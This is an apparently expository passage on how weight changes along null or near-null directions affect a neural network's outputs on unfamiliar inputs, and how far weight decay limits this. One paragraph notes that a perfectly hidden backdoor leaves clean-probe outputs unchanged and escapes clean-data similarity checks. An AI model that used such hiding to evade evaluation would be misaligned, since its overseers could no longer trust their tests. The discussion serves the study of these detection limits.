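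The length of the gradient's component in the null space measures how sensitive the output for an input is to null-space perturbations. For $(1,2)$ it is about 5.1, compared with 14 for the whole gradient, and for $(0,2)$ it is zero. In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) use this length to flag unreliable predictions, with the near-null space of the training loss in place of the exact null space. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds on each of four small datasets. The correlation between this length and the networks' disagreement on test inputs was between 0.50 and 0.87. Computing the length requires no labels for the new inputs, so one could use it to check whether a supposedly inert direction affects the outputs for those inputs.

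The vision transformer's behaviour carried over fairly well to new images, but less well to unusual ones. After the walks that Huang and colleagues steered by nearest neighbours, the networks made the same prediction as the original on about 85 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images and about 60 per cent of sketches. Larger probe sets preserved accuracy on new images better. They also let the representation move further, because the walk stayed within its loss limit for longer.

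Testing a network on ordinary inputs cannot rule out a change that affects only special inputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes a network that learned a backdoor, a response to a particular trigger. Similarity measures that used only clean data, without the trigger, missed it. A weight change that installed a perfectly hidden backdoor would not change the outputs on a clean probe set, but it would matter a great deal on inputs with the trigger.

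### How far weight decay helps

Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) give a reason to worry less about new inputs. Suppose the training activations that enter a weight matrix are always zero along some direction $c$. The part of the matrix that acts on $c$ can then change without affecting the outputs on the training data. Weight decay pushes this part towards zero whatever direction $c$ is, because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which stays the same if we rotate the coordinates. Once that part reaches zero, an activation along $c$ from a new input has no effect on the matrix's output.

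Without weight decay, training does not shrink the parameters along directions with no gradient. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning* (2026) gives an example in which gradient descent leaves the parameters at their large initial values along such directions, while weight decay removes those large values.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) provides some experimental support. It compares small transformers that perform well on inputs like their training data but can follow different rules on unfamiliar ones. With weight decay, all the one-layer models followed the same rule. Without it, 18 of 30 followed another rule, based on the first symbol, and reached only about 55 per cent accuracy on the unfamiliar inputs. The paper suggests that weight decay helps remove leftover features that aren't needed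 for ordinary inputs.

But weight decay shrinks unused weights slowly. In its common form, it multiplies an unused weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each training step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight still has 37 per cent of its starting value after 10,000 steps and 5 per cent after 30,000.

It also doesn't remove every weight in the near-null space. Suppose the loss along a direction is $\frac12 h(w - w_0)^2$ and the penalty is $\frac12\lambda w^2$. Their sum is smallest at

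$$w = \frac{h}{h+\lambda}\,w_0.$$

With $h = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the weight keeps 91 per cent of its preferred value $w_0$. A direction that matters strongly on one input in a thousand can have an average curvature this low. A researcher might use a cutoff that counts the direction as near-null, even though training has kept the weight because of its effect on those rare inputs.

The argument also does not cover every exactly null direction. The weight $W_{21}$ is null on both probe inputs, although there is no unused activation direction here. Weight decay would still pull $W_{21}$ from $-1$ towards 0. Setting it to 0 leaves the outputs on $x$ and $x'$ unchanged but raises the output on $(1,2)$ from 20 to 25, and the two probe inputs do not determine which of those values is better.

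Favoring small weights also makes representations less arbitrary. Theiss and colleagues show that in networks with one hidden layer, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute a given function removes the features that don't contribute to it. The size of each remaining feature then matches its contribution. Training only approximates this choice, and the result doesn't cover deep networks.

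The most important limitation is that weight decay shrinks the weights along an unused direction without making the network insensitive to changes in them. If a new input produces an activation $a$ along $c$, a change $\Delta W$ still shifts the next layer's pre-activations by $\Delta W\,a$, even if the old weights there were zero. Belrose and Scherlis saw this kind of effect in a digit classifier, where steps that hardly affected its predictions on digits changed its response to white noise. Weight decay therefore makes it safer to delete unused weights, because they are already small, but it doesn't make it safer to replace them with new values.

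The restoration steps in the walks include no penalty on large weights. In the recurrent network, the spectral radius of the recurrent weights (the size of their largest eigenvalue) grew during the random walk. When Huang and colleagues made the input pulses stronger than in training, the network at the end of that walk lost accuracy, but the other three they compared, including the original, did not.
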